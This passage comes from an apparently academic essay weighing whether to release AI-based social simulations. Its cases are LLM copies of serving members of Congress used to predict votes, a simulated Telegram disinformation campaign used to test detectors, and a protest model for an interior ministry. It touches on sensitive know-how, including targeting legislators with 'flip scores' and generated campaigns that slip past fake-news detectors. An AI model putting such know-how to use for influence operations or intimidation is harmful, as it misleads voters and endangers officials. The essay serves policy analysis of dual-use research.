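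Openness can also help defenders. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that computer security specialists overwhelmingly support research on dual-use security and privacy tools. The functions that criminals misuse also protect dissidents and journalists, and people have to study the harms to reduce them. Schroeder and colleagues make a similar case for simulating AI swarms. They think simulation may be the "only reliable window" into a hostile swarm's behaviour, because defenders cannot see how the swarm makes its decisions.

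Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lessons of computer security carry over easily. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. Social weaknesses are harder to fix. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice, which is too useful to give up.

Flaws in physical locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and knew of no complete remedy short of replacing the master-key system. Knowledge of which messages keep people from voting is more like this lock flaw than a software flaw. An electoral commission can warn voters about a false claim, but it has no quick way to keep them from being discouraged.

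Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security, however, and say that the wider benefits of open science could still justify publication. Those benefits are considerable in social science. Social scientists already have to work around unclear rules, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a change in an AI company's terms could force a project to change direction after a funder has paid for a specific result. A vague ban on sensitive simulations would add to this uncertainty and, like unclear terms, would mostly deter careful researchers.

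Given these drawbacks, present evidence does not justify restricting the whole field. The drawbacks are much smaller if a team publishes its methods and results and withholds only a prompt tuned for persuasion or a file of personal profiles.

### Who decides

Researchers usually decide for themselves what to release, but papers in neighbouring fields often give little attention to preventing misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers about LLM agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57% mentioned the potential for dual use, but only 15% reported specific countermeasures. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of security research on language technology, found that most papers discussed misuse only as an afterthought or not at all. Neither survey covers social simulation, but both suggest that researchers need outside help with these decisions.

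Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy research groups and countries. Commey explains that commercial incentives could contribute, because a company that sells access to a model earns money from restricting it, whether or not the restriction improves security. But a company that profits from wide adoption may release too much, because misuse harms other people.

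A government may be even less neutral, since it could misuse the research itself. Schroeder and colleagues warn that state tools for countering online manipulation could also suppress dissent. Making universities give up their simulators while ministries and technology companies kept theirs would further advantage the institutions that already have the most power over the public.

Whittlestone and Ovadya think that well-established procedures and institutions could reduce this danger. These procedures and institutions would have to settle who takes part in decisions, what process they follow and who pays for it. Biosafety and computer security already have such institutions, but simulation research does not, so nobody yet has a good claim to impose broad restrictions on it.

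More limited measures need less authority. For example, a team can keep its own interview transcripts private without controlling anyone else's research. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern, but stressed the good reasons to favour openness in general. For simulations, an outside assessment could begin with tools that target or imitate real people.

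### Degrees of restriction

Whittlestone and Ovadya divide decisions about release into what to share, when to share it and with whom. They note that AI researchers seldom publish everything anyway, often for practical or commercial reasons. A team with a sensitive simulation has four main options:

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Publish | Malicious users gain little or can easily get a substitute |
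| Publish in part | The team can separate the dangerous component from the findings |
| Limit users | Others need the dangerous component for checking or defence, and someone can vet them |
| Do not do the work | The expected user is likely to cause serious harm, and no safeguard would bind that user |

A team can combine these responses, for example by publishing its results and giving only vetted researchers the software.

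### Copies of serving legislators

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, built simulated copies of serving members of Congress. They compiled a public dataset, which they update daily, of more than 3 million posts from members' official Twitter/X accounts. To imitate a member, they told a small open-weight model that it was that person and showed it one relevant past post. For 16 of the 100 members tested, the generated posts were no easier to distinguish from real ones than two sets of the member's real posts were from each other.

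The researchers also used the copies to predict votes. They asked each copy 20 questions about a bill and compared its answers with those of copies of members whose votes were known. The median accuracy across 13 bills was 87%, although assuming that members would vote with their party was sometimes more accurate.

They then calculated a "flip score" to estimate which senators might break with their party after the House of Representatives had voted:

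flip score = 1 ÷ distance to the nearest House member of the same party who broke with it

The distance measures how much two copies' answers differ. Across four bills, senators with higher scores were more likely to vote against their party. Helm and colleagues suggest that activists, constituents and lobbyists could use the scores to decide which senators to contact. Someone could also use the scores to choose whom to threaten, or use the copies to write false statements.

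The premise about substitutes decides this case. The posts are public, and the instruction to imitate a member is one sentence long. *PoliticalSim* (2026) describes an earlier system that predicts legislators' votes from their Wikipedia profiles. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a simulation of European Parliament votes that scored 0.793 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. Withholding one more system would do little to stop a determined user. Professional lobbyists may already know which senators are undecided, so a public tool could help ordinary constituents more than it helps lobbyists.

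Such models could also help voters understand their parties. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) builds agents from lawmakers' legislative records and links agents from the same party. The aim is to represent differences of opinion within a party, which votes can hide because members often vote as their party tells them to.

When a language-model copy of a representative is built only from the public record, its developers should publish it and label what it writes as simulated. Helm and colleagues suggest also including emails to constituents, but these are private and could reveal why someone had asked a representative for help. A team that used such emails should withhold both the emails and any model that might reproduce them.

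### A simulated disinformation campaign

A platform that wants to test its defences needs examples of attacks. *BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that releasing malicious bots on a live social network would deceive users who had not agreed to take part. A contained simulation avoids this problem, but someone still has to create a campaign that others might reuse.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram during the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then inserted AI-written campaigns into both these messages and a simulated version of the network, and tested whether detection software could find the campaigns.

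The simulated network was poorly suited to testing detectors. Its ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones were, by the software's measure, so every detector failed. The simulation was therefore less useful to defenders than its realistic timing might suggest.

The tests on real data were more useful and revealed a risk to ordinary users. In the hardest test, a detector set to catch 80% of the campaign's channels wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative-geopolitics" channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. These figures are rough because some groups of channels were small, but they are still a good reason to publish the evaluation before a platform relies on such a detector.

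This case depends on whether restriction would lose more benefit than the harm it would prevent. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could restrict part of their work and still keep most of its benefit. They released the detector code, the evaluation scripts and labels showing which channels belonged to each campaign. They withheld the campaign texts and prompts, and offered the software that generated the campaigns to researchers on request. Every story in the campaigns was fictional, and nothing was posted to a real platform.

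Publishing in part and limiting who can use the generator is the right combination, though someone must still decide who counts as a researcher. Releasing a detector also carries some risk. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Publishing the code for a well-known detection method adds little to this risk, but a platform should keep the exact settings of its live system private.

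Other simulated campaigns may need tighter limits. Olejnik and colleagues ran campaigns that tried to increase trust in Russia and reduce trust in public institutions, aims a real operator might have. Their software records the prompts used in each run so that others can trace the results. Publishing the complete record would make the research easier to reproduce but could also give an operator a campaign to adapt. The team could publish the measurements and let vetted reviewers inspect the full record.

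### A protest model for an interior ministry

Suppose an interior ministry offers to pay a university team to model how protests grow and how people respond to different kinds of policing. *YuLan-OneSim* already includes a general version of this model in its "Rebellion" scenario. With invented citizens, the scenario mainly serves to explore theories, but the ministry could add arrest records and use the results to direct its police.

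Limiting publication would not prevent that, because the ministry would receive the model under its contract. It could even make matters worse by preventing journalists and lawyers from examining a tool the police were using.

The decisive premise concerns who has the competence and legitimacy to decide. The ministry has too much at stake to be the only judge of how it may use the model. In this case, the preconditions that Luo and colleagues propose would require people independent of the ministry to validate the model and give protesters a say in its design and a way to challenge its use.

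A ministry might accept such terms for a study of crowd safety. The team could model which streets police should keep open so that people can leave, use no data on identifiable protesters, and publish the whole study. If the ministry insists on choosing the questions, supplying arrest records and keeping the results secret, the team should decline the work.

The ministry could object that better forecasts would prevent injuries, because police could avoid a tactic if they knew it would cause panic. But the crowd safety study could provide much of that benefit. The secret version could also show which tactic would discourage the most people from protesting, and nobody outside the ministry would know whether the ministry had asked that question.

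If one team refuses, another might take the money, so a single refusal may achieve little. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field applies here too. If every qualified team refused, the ministry would have to rely on its own staff, who would probably take longer and might produce a worse model. The case for refusing is therefore stronger if universities or professional associations adopt a common rule. Where courts cannot hold the police to a contract, the team's only dependable safeguard is to refuse before building anything.
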